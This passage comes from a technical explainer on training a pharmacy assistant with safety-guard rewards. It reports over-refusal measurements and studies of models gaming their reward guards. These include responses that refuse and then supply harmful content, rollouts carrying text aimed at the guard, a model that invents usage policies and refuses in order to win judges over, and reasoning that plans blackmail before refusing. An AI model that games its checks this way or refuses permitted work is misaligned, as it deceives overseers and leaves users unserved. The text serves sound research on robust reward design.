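| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| **With thinking** | | | | | |
| Before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

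The guard-only reward produced a model that was almost perfectly safe because it refused almost everything in the safety test. Its Arena-Hard score fell by only one or two points, and its scores in a mathematics competition rose slightly, so the excessive refusals were apparently mostly limited to prompts like those it was trained on. That would be little help to a pharmacy, where ordinary questions about doses look a lot like forbidden ones.

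The refusal rates are hard to interpret because refusing was a proper response to most of the test set, which had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts. At most 2,000 of those were harmful, so it refused at least 135 of the benign prompts, or 64%. The same calculation for thinking mode gives a minimum of about half the benign prompts.

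The hybrid model's low rate of 5.3% is less informative. It means about 117 refusals, and in principle all of them could have been on benign prompts, which would be more than half of the benign set. Wang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B refused none of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. If it also refused no benign prompts here, the fall from 12.9% to 5.3% after training came entirely from refusing fewer harmful ones.

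The reward formula penalizes every refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, so the highest-scoring response to a harmful prompt is a safe answer that helps in some other way. Like the product reward of Jiang and colleagues, this formula suits the pharmacy as long as the alternative is actually safe.

The two judges disagree on that question. WildGuard rated 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses in non-thinking mode unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe, about seven times as many. They had agreed almost perfectly about the guard-only model, but nearly all of its responses were refusals, which are much easier to judge than partial help with a harmful request. WildGuard's estimate could also be lower because it misses some of the same harmful responses as Qwen3Guard, as guards tended to do in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of Qwen3Guard either,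 because an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

Part of the hybrid model's lower safety score may come from how its reward treats responses labeled "controversial". Unlike the guard-only reward, the hybrid formula penalizes only unsafe responses and refusals, so if the team applied it literally, controversial responses did not receive the −10 penalty.

The hybrid reward may also have made the model less capable. Its GPQA score in thinking mode fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, and its mathematics competition score fell from 65.6% to 63.5%. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance could explain some of the drop, and without thinking the score fell by less than a point. A pharmacy would still want to test its assistant's knowledge of medicines before and after training, because none of these rewards measures whether an answer is correct.

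### Measuring over-refusal

A test for over-refusal has to report results on allowed and forbidden prompts separately. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) has 250 safe questions that look like unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. The unsafe questions are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

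The team read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions where the context made a violent word harmless, fully refusing 24 of 25, including one about killing someone in a video game. Röttger and colleagues think models like this react to individual words instead of the meaning of the question. A pharmacy assistant with the same weakness would refuse to describe the signs of an overdose, even though the written policy explicitly allows this.

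Counting refusals automatically is error-prone. When GPT-4 answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster, it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and a check for stock phrases counted this as a refusal. The check counted 13.2% of GPT-4's responses to safe questions as refusals, compared with 8.4% when counted by hand, including partial refusals. Many good answers from a pharmacy also begin with an apology or sympathy. When GPT-4 was the judge, it overlooked partial refusals, finding them in only 5.6% of Llama 2's responses. If the detector used in a reward also overlooks them, the trained model can avoid the penalty by partially refusing.

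XSTest consists of short, simple questions in English, with no earlier conversation. Its creators stress that a good score proves little, although a bad score does reveal a weakness. With 250 questions, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The test has also become easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of the safe questions properly.

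OR-Bench is larger and harder. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each into five prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, plus 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, which suggests that most models had become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

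The main weakness of OR-Bench is its labels. In a comparison with experts, the voting models labeled 16% of the harmful prompts safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too, and they believe the true share is lower. But 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted prompts is 1,440, more than the entire hard subset. Harmful prompts that were accepted would likely end up in that subset, because it consists of prompts that good models refused. Unless later checks removed them, some refusals on the hard subset are correct, and a model that answers all of it may be less safe. The subset also depends on which models were leading in 2024.

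Neither benchmark is based on the pharmacy's rules. A better test for the pharmacy would have perhaps 300 allowed questions, each paired with a forbidden one that differs by a few words. For example, the allowed question might be how to mix a tablet into yoghurt for the customer's father, and the forbidden one how to do it so that he won't notice. Pharmacists would label full and partial refusals and report the results for allowed and forbidden questions separately. None of these questions should appear in the training data.

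### Adding questions that deserve an answer

The Qwen team corrected for refusals without training on any benign prompts. Most other projects change the training prompts as well. After their runs on only harmful prompts failed, Kim and colleagues developed TARS, which trains on harmful requests, ordinary requests and ambiguous prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench. TARS chooses the reward based on the prompt's type.

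On harmful prompts, the reward comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that returns a harm score between 0 and 1 for each of several topics. A response earns 1 minus its highest score, or the full 1 if that score is below 0.1. The team added this cutoff to leave the model more freedom, and it also stops GRPO from magnifying tiny differences between safe responses. On the other prompts, a general reward model favours answering because it scores how well the response completes the task.

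The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mixtures of prompts, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful. More harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more and reason less, so a developer can choose a balance by adjusting the mixture. When harmful prompts made up half or more of the mixture, including ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. The case for separate rewards is weaker, because applying the general reward model to harmful prompts too gave nearly the same tradeoff between safety and refusals, though over a narrower range.

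Wang and colleagues also reward each type of prompt differently, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. On a harmful prompt, a safe response earns 1.5. On a harmless prompt that sounds harmful, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying adds 1.0. Refusing therefore earns 0.5, while an answer judged safe earns 1.5. An answer wrongly flagged as unsafe still earns 1.0 for complying, so answering earns more than refusing at any false positive rate.

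Like AlphaAlign, this design relies on correct prompt labels. If someone mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless, a violating answer earns 1.0 and a refusal 0.5, even when the guard catches the violation. The pharmacy would need to take particular care when labeling questions like the two about yoghurt.

Training raised Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses from 65.7% to 98.9% and cut its refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 19.8% to 6.0%. But its average refusal rate over five tests barely changed, because refusals rose on the other four, including from 3.2% to 7.6% on XSTest. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, so the model improved on the one test that resembled its training data. Qwen3Guard both supplied the reward and judged the results, which probably inflates the safety score.

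Training on written examples had first raised the model's average refusal rate to 16.3%, and reinforcement learning then lowered refusals on all five tests. The reward apparently reversed most of the earlier increase, but it did not make the model generally more willing to answer than the original.

A penalty and a helpfulness bonus can also fail to prevent new refusals. Zhang and colleagues used both in AlphaAlign and measured how often models complied with safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Compliance rose from 88.9% to 91.3% on each of two 3-billion-parameter models, but fell from 96.3% to 93.1% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model already answered nearly all of these questions, so training had more room to lower its compliance than to raise it. A developer whose model already complies this often should measure refusals before training and be prepared for the reward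 to increase them.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before answering can notice that an alarming question is harmless. To test whether this helps, Kim and colleagues trained one version of their model with reasoning and one without, using the same prompts and rewards. The version with reasoning refused less at a given level of safety. But models trained to copy a stronger model's written reasoning did worse overall than the version trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning.

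The trained model also varied the length of its reasoning, using about 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that should come from a professional. A pharmacy's difficult cases are closer to the second group. Longer reasoning is only weak evidence of better judgement, though, because a model can write at length to justify a decision it has already made.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models' reasoning rarely explored anything harmful. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful as well. They concluded that the models could not consider a dangerous interpretation and still answer safely, and they set out to train that skill directly.

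On harmful prompts, the SEAR method uses the Moderation API to give the reasoning more reward the more harmful it is, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer more reward the safer it is. On harmless prompts, it rewards being helpful and not refusing. The first version added the two safety rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, and this spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. The final version calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so each reward affects only its own part of the response, and this kept the harmful reasoning under control.

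SEAR's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The same model trained with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and a 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. SEAR's answers were also safer when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. Their average safety score on one set of harmful prompts was 0.901, against 0.869 with the answer-only reward.

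The combined measure makes the comparison hard to judge. It is the quadratic mean, √((*s*² + *a*²) / 2), where *s* is the rate of resisting attacks and *a* the rate of answering harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would have an *s* of 1 and an *a* of 0, yet still score 0.71. The measure therefore favours models whose two rates are unequal, and a lead of two to four hundredths could come from either rate. Each model in the controlled comparison was also an average of four training runs, which reduces the effect of chance but hides how much the runs differed.

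A stronger objection to rewarding harmful reasoning is that it makes the model harder for the developer to monitor, even if users never see the reasoning. In one published example, the model plans a blackmail scheme, notes that it should decline, and then returns to structuring the threats before it finally refuses. A monitor that searches the reasoning for harmful plans would find them constantly, and would have trouble telling whether the model really intended to help with blackmail or was only writing what training had rewarded.

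Kim and Kumar suggest that other kinds of exploration may reduce over-refusal more effectively than the most harmful kind. For the pharmacy, a safer experiment would be to tell the assistant to consider both an innocent and a harmful reading of each question, and to keep scoring only the answer. A question about crushing tablets has an obvious innocent reading, since many people have trouble swallowing them.

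## How training can exploit the guard's mistakes

Training makes responses that the guard flags less likely. It doesn't discourage violations that the guard misses, and it may reward them, so a kind of violation that is rare in the audit can become common in the trained model's output. This can happen if the model occasionally produces a violation that the guard misses, because each update reinforces high-scoring responses regardless of why they scored well. It doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of the guard or any intent to deceive it.

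### How a rare miss spreads

For a single prompt, the training objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence) has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. GRPO only approximates this solution, partly because it rescales the rewards, but the formula shows how a rare response can spread.

Suppose a customer asks how to medicate her father without his knowledge. The starting model declines 70% of the time, gives a plainly worded violation 29% of the time, and gives a violation written as a recipe 1% of the time. A response earns 1 if the guard passes it, plus 0.5 if it helps with the request. The guard catches every plain violation and misses every recipe, so declining earns 1, a plain violation 0.5 and a recipe 1.5. With these invented numbers, the formula gives:

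| | Declines | Plain violation | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| β = 0.25 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| β = 0.1 | 32% | 0.1% | 68% |

Auditing the starting model would show that the guard misses one violation in 30. After the model is trained with β at 0.1, the guard flags one in a thousand of its responses, although 68% of them break the policy.

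The recipes become more common because they receive a higher reward than refusals. Without the helpfulness bonus, both would receive a reward of 1 and there would still be one recipe for every 70 refusals, so recipes could never exceed about 1.4% of responses. A reward function that rewards helpfulness on harmful prompts, as the Qwen team's hybrid reward does, is therefore more vulnerable to the guard's misses than one that rewards it only on other prompts.

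*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced this effect by planting errors in a program that checked answers to arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors only slowed training. But when the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

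Whether a planted error did damage depended largely on how often the starting model produced the pattern and whether answers with that pattern were better or worse than average by the true standard. Common patterns that went with wrong answers ruined the model, while rare ones usually died out because correct answers received the same reward and were more common, as with the recipes when there is no bonus.

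A checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how well the trained model would do. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value, and training against it levelled off early. Another accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value. It made fewer errors at first, but the model trained against it ended up worse, probably because the errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

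In the pharmacy's audit, acceptable responses pass 95% of the time and violating responses pass 10% of the time. If those errors were random, the difference in average reward between the two would be 0.85 instead of 1, and the main effect would be slower training. But if all the violating responses that pass are recipes, the same error rates can lead to the result in the last row above. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it.

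Some systematic errors don't spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring errors in the tests used to reward programming models. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the reward but didn't change accuracy on other problems, and that the amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 training steps.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

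Some guards treat the wording of a refusal as evidence that the whole response is safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues traced this to the guards' training data in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". Developers often collect safe examples from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't, so the training data rarely includes responses that refuse and then help anyway.

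The team added a short refusal sentence to harmful responses and left the rest of each response unchanged. They counted a failure when any of three such sentences changed the guard's correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". The table shows failures as a share of all 282 harmful responses in the test when the added sentence came at the start of the response. The control column shows the same measure for three sentences that didn't refuse anything.

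| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8 billion | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the unaltered harmful responses, so the added sentences reversed 56% of its correct verdicts. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 data, whose safe examples also include answers that explain a danger or offer another kind of help. They were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. But they caught 71% and 65% of the unaltered harmful responses, about the same as WildGuard, so they weren't more accurate overall.

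Smaller guards were generally weaker. With the sentence at the start of the response, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 failed 18.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In each of three families, the smaller guard did worse by 6 to 7.5 points, averaged over two datasets and three positions of the sentence in the response.

A penalty for refusing doesn't fully solve this problem. Some guards also classify whether a response is a refusal, so a response that refuses and then complies might lose reward as a refusal even if the guard calls it harmless. But when an added sentence changed WildGuard's verdict to "harmless", it also changed the refusal label to "refusal" in only 62% of cases, and in only 19% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Most of the other responses presumably still counted as compliance and would have received neither penalty. During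 training with WildGuard as the reward, Lee and colleagues saw responses that refused and then supplied the harmful content.

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards without retraining their weights. They learned an on-off switch for each attention head and neuron. They trained the switches so that the components left on would reproduce the guard's good verdicts and those switched off would reproduce its mistaken ones. A penalty kept the switched-off set small. They then permanently disabled that set, which was between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

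The repair cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's from 37.7% to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner's smaller version still failed on 11.7% of harmful responses. Each repair took at most a few hours on one GPU and adds no computation to a verdict. Average F1 for harmfulness fell by only 0.3 points on the same benchmark, though the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 3.2 points less harm. The repair also worked on other datasets and with the sentence elsewhere in the response, but the team tested it with the same three sentences they used to build it. A model in training can try other wordings, so the pharmacy should test a repaired guard on new ones before using it as a reward.

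### Loopholes in the written policy

A response can also follow the wording of the policy and still do what the policy was meant to prevent. Suppose a customer says that two painkiller tablets aren't helping. Rule A forbids telling her to take a third, so the guard flags that answer. Another answer recommends adding a full dose of a cold remedy. Both products contain paracetamol, and together they exceed the daily maximum, but this answer is safe under the policy as written because each dose is within the limit on its own packaging.

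The guard has applied the rule correctly, so the audit counts no error, and two pharmacists labelling strictly by the policy would agree with the guard. Training would favour the two-product answer, which passes and also looks more helpful than a refusal. To find such cases, the pharmacy can also ask its pharmacists whether they would give each passing response to a customer.

The repair is to count the ingredient instead of the product:

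> **Definition.** The labelled maximum is the largest single or daily dose of an active ingredient that the packaging allows. It applies to the total from every product the response recommends or the customer is already taking. **Borderline example.** "Take the cold remedy as well as your painkiller" violates Rule A if the products share an ingredient and the total exceeds its maximum, but not if they share none.

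The new rule is harder for the guard to apply because it depends on what each product contains. A small guard may need an ingredient list in its prompt, which slows every verdict. The guard may also start flagging harmless answers that mention two products, so the pharmacy has to repeat that part of the audit.

This repair is necessary even with a better guard. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models on medical answers, using lists of criteria as the reward. Of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't see the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

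### Text that addresses the guard

Each rollout becomes part of the guard's prompt, so it can contain text that works as an instruction to the guard or a claim about what the verdict should be. The training code should treat rollouts as untrusted input, even though they come from the developer's own model.

Fine-tuning a model to apply policies doesn't necessarily help it resist such text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user message tries to make the model output a phrase that its system message forbids. Both guards scored lower than their base models: 0.728 against 0.780 for the larger guard, and 0.512 against 0.639 for the smaller. However, the larger guard did better than its base model on a test of keeping the system message secret. The forbidden-phrase test also used ordinary chat instead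 of classification, so the scores are a reason to check how often text in a rollout would change a verdict, but they don't measure it.

Lee and colleagues checked Jev this way by adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful responses. At most 1.7% of Jev's harmful verdicts changed, and none of its confident ones did. In their question, they instructed Jev to ignore a response's claims about its own safety, which may have helped. But they used fixed sentences, and training can search for more effective ones.

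*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to score well with judges that reasoned about the general quality of a response. The models learned to fool these judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. This also fooled stronger judges that had no part in the training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This happened even though the team had already added a rule to the training judges' prompt to prevent responses aimed at raising the score.

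For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be a response that cites an invented rule against quoting label doses. A guard would probably pass it, as it passes most refusals, and a helpfulness judge that treated the rule as real might also score it highly. The prompts for the guard and the helpfulness judge should specify that only the rules in the policy section are valid. The code should also remove any text in a rollout that imitates the markers between sections.

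### Reasoning that misstates the policy

A guard that reasons before its verdict can misstate a rule and then apply the misstated version. OpenAI chose not to train its guards' reasoning directly, so that it would stay useful for understanding their decisions, and says this choice is why the reasoning may contain invented content. Training often checks only the parts of a guard's output that are easy to score. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard whose rewards covered the output format, the choice of policy and the final label, but not whether its explanation was true.

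Training can exploit a misstatement that the guard makes regularly, while an occasional one adds noise. Rule B bans hiding medicine "even if the motive is kind". Suppose the pharmacy's guard often restates it as a ban on hiding medicine "without a good reason". Responses that mention the daughter's concern for her father would then pass more often, and the trained model would learn to mention it.

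One simple check is to have the guard quote the rule it applies and compare the quotation with the policy in code. If they don't match, the code can run the guard again or leave the rollout out of the update. This catches invented rules, but it misses cases where the guard quotes Rule B correctly and then makes an exception to it. The pharmacists can look for these exceptions by reading the guard's reasoning for a sample of the passes.

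### What each remedy buys and costs

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger guard | Misses caused by weak judgement or misleading wording | Policy loopholes and misses that large guards share | Slower, more expensive verdicts |
| Second guard with different training data | Misses specific to one guard | Misses that both guards share | Twice as many guard calls and more false positives |
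| Stronger KL penalty | Drift towards forms that the starting model rarely used | The starting model's own violations | Slower improvement |
| New labels from rollouts | Misses that people have found | Misses that appear later | Expert time and a new audit |
| Clearer written policy | Loopholes | The guard's own errors | A longer prompt and a new audit |

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether better judges are harder to exploit. Wang used GRPO to train two small models on school mathematics, rewarding answers that a fixed judge marked correct. Wang gave the judges each problem and the proposed solution, but not the right answer. Wang measured how many wrong answers a judge accepted later in training that it would have rejected at the start.

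More accurate judges were exploited less. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the rank correlation between a judge's initial accuracy and this measure of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the smaller model, the measure was 98% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 82% with a 3-billion one and 37% with a 7-billion one. But size alone did not reliably predict exploitation, because a Llama judge about the same size as the largest Qwen judge reached 67% and an OLMo judge 85%.

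Even the best judge became much less useful as a reward during training, going from accepting 16–22% of wrong answers to accepting about half. Neither trained model became detectably better at solving new problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points. These runs had no KL penalty, which probably made exploitation easier. With 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead over the trained model.

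*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly reports that weakening a judge made a model exploit it sooner. Adding a critic to argue against each answer reduced this exploitation, but it requires a second model during training.

These results may not fully apply to guards. Wang's judges were general models, whereas most guards are fine-tuned classifiers, and Wang cites work in which fine-tuned judges of mathematics were especially easy to exploit. A stronger judge may also miss the same harmful responses as the guard. Lee and colleagues gave two much stronger general models ten responses that people had labelled harmful but Jev had confidently passed. The models caught only one, although the annotators often disagreed about such cases.

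A second guard helps most when its training data differs from the first one's. Pairing WildGuard with a guard trained on Aegis2 data would cover much of WildGuard's weakness for refusal wording. If the reward requires both guards to pass a response, a violation gets through only if both miss it. But two guards that each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable responses would together flag nearly 10% if their errors were independent. Guards also miss some of the same violations, as Jev and the open guards did. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

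The invented table above shows why a stronger KL penalty holds back the recipes but also preserves the plain violations that training was meant to remove. Lee and colleagues trained Llama twice with a penalty ten times as strong and half the learning rate. Late in training, 5.9% of responses to harmful prompts were still harmful in both runs, compared with 3.0% and 4.0% in the two standard runs. There was no clear reduction in harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, which made up 1.0% and 1.1% of the total, compared with 0.5% and 1.3% in the standard runs. The runs with the stronger penalty did keep more of the model's general helpfulness.

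New labels address the misses that people find, but the model being trained can exploit others. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining judges on text that had fooled them. Wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, but a new search found text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Using correct labels as the reward in some steps is more reliable, but it takes many labels. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker every tenth step was enough when the planted error had only limited the model's progress. When the error had ruined the model, they needed the correct checker every second step. In a run of 76,800 rollouts, every tenth step would require 7,680 labels and every second step 38,400. At a minute per label, a pharmacist would need 128 or 640 hours. The pharmacy could more realistically pause training every 50 steps, label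 100 responses that the guard passed with high confidence, and correct the policy or the guard before continuing.

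## Monitoring the training run and auditing its result

As the assistant trains, the guard can miss a larger share of violations even while it misses fewer in total, so the pharmacy has to track both figures. In the audit before training, 200 of 1,000 responses violated the policy, and the guard passed 20 of them, or 10%. Suppose the trained assistant, given the same prompts, produces only 19 violations, of which the guard catches 9 and passes 10 (these figures are also invented). The guard now misses 53% of violations, but the number it misses has fallen by half.

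Lee and colleagues use "concentration" for this pattern, in which training removes caught violations faster than missed ones, and "escape" for cases where the amount of missed harm grows. If the guard had caught 9 violations and passed 30, the total would still have fallen from 200 to 39, and most safety scores would have improved. But a pharmacy that also used the guard as its filter would have sent customers 30 violations instead of 20.

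The share and the amount are linked:

amount of passed harm = share of responses that are harmful × share of harmful responses that the guard passes

In the first example, missed violations fall from 2% of responses (20% × 10%) to 1% (1.9% × 53%). Escape happens when the share of violations missed grows by a larger factor than the violations shrink. Lee and colleagues call this share the gate-pass rate (GPR), and they call missed violations as a share of responses the passed-harm rate (PHR). Both measures cover only responses to harmful prompts and count only confident misses, which for Jev are harmful responses passed with at least 0.93 confidence.

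### The Jev training runs

Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 300 steps per run. They compared six reward designs, with two random seeds for each. Two reference judges scored the rollouts for measurement only. Qwen3Guard scored all 76,800 rollouts in each run, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored every response to a harmful prompt and a fifth of the rest.

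The team compared the first 50 steps with the last 150 and called a change significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows the Llama runs, with one line per seed. All figures are percentages of responses to harmful prompts.

| Reward | Harmful, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
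| | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 7.7 → 3.0 | 1.25 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| | 13.2 → 1.7 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| Jev's probability, with unsure cases sent to GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 → 14.3 | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.03 → 1.11 |
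| | 15.0 → 11.6 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 0.92 → 1.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 13.5 → 10.3 | 1.67 → 2.71 | 1.03 → 1.17 |
| | 20.9 → 13.2 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.41 → 1.29 |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability with or without the helpfulness term, including the Qwen runs and three extra Llama runs with different training settings. The amount of passed harm fell in all eleven as measured with Qwen3Guard (significantly in seven) and in ten as measured with gpt-oss. The missed share rose in most runs, so the usual result was concentration.

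The binary reward led to escape. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both significant increases, even though the second run produced over a third fewer harmful responses. This would not have shown up on HarmBench, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. It showed up only faintly on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, where the harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022.

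The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Only a tenth of the harmful prompts were about health, so the other prompts still accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total increase. The health finding is uncertain because the team split the prompts after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's results showed no significant change on the health prompts. Still, nearly all of a pharmacy's prompts are about health, so it has a particular reason to avoid a binary reward unless its own tests show no escape.

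The runs with WildGuard as the reward show why one reference judge isn't enough. By Qwen3Guard's labels, harmful responses almost disappeared and passed harm hardly changed. By gpt-oss's labels, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the added harmful responses opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can misclassify harmful responses that contain refusal wording, so training had exploited a weakness shared by the reward and the main reference judge. StrongREJECT scores supported the gpt-oss result, rising from 0.018 for the starting model to 0.046 and 0.031 at the end of the two runs.

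### Why the binary reward did worse

Lee and colleagues suggest that binary rewards give a sparse, oversized signal. The size can't be the main reason missed harm grew, because GRPO's normalization removes nearly all of the difference in size. The signal was sparse, since 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no signal, and this can slow learning a great deal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of four in which 69% of the groups gave no gradient and the model gained only 2.9 points in 200 steps. But slow learning doesn't explain why missed harm grew. On Qwen, GPT-4o-mini's binary verdicts left 85–86% of groups without a signal, and missed harm still fell slightly.

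A better explanation may be that the two rewards differ in how they treat a harmful response that the guard confidently rates as safe. Suppose the guard gives seven refusals a 1% probability of harm and gives one harmful response 5%. Under the binary reward, all eight responses get 1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the probability reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the harmful response gets 0.95, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. The same normalization that can punish a refusal for naming a tablet can therefore also punish a violation that the guard passes, as long as the guard gives it a slightly higher probability of harm than the refusals.

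If the group also contains a violation that the guard flags, both rewards reinforce the confident miss, but only the probability reward ever discourages it. That would explain why missed harm shrank under the probability reward and grew under the other. Lee and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, but a team with saved rollouts could test it by comparing the guard's probabilities for confident misses with those for refusals in the same groups. The explanation also suggests that a probability reward will fail when the guard scores violations as being just as safe as refusals. WildGuard may well have scored responses that refuse and then comply this way.

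### Adding helpfulness or a second judge

Using Jev's probability as the only reward made both models safer but less useful. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions, the trained Llama models won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the starting model. When the reward also included a helpfulness term on harmless prompts, they won 59% and 53%, and the success rate of HarmBench requests fell from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3%. Their answers were about 30% shorter than the starting model's, so a preference for long answers can't explain the wins.

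Qwen improved less. Its win rates rose from 17% and 20% with the probability alone to 44% and 47% with the helpfulness term, still below the starting model. The helpfulness term also didn't solve over-refusal. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the Llama models refused 43% and 23% of prompts, compared with 29% before training, and the Qwen models refused 70% and 27%, compared with 18%. Refusal rates differed so much between seeds that a pharmacy can't predict its own rate from either run.

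Sending uncertain verdicts to a second judge did little to improve safety and increased refusals. When Jev's confidence was below 0.93, GPT-4o-mini classified the response as harmful or harmless instead. On Llama, it flagged 62–72% of the responses in this group that the reference judges labelled harmful. But it also flagged 58% of the harmless responses in a human-labelled sample. Llama's refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose to 50% and 39%, and its HarmBench results were not clearly better than with Jev alone.

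Using the second judge on every response, including Jev's confident misses, would not have helped much either, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with Jev on 97–98% of the responses where Jev was confident. It therefore seems better to use a stronger judge to monitor the run than to include it in the reward. Keeping it out of the reward also prevents training from optimizing against it.

### What people found in the passed responses

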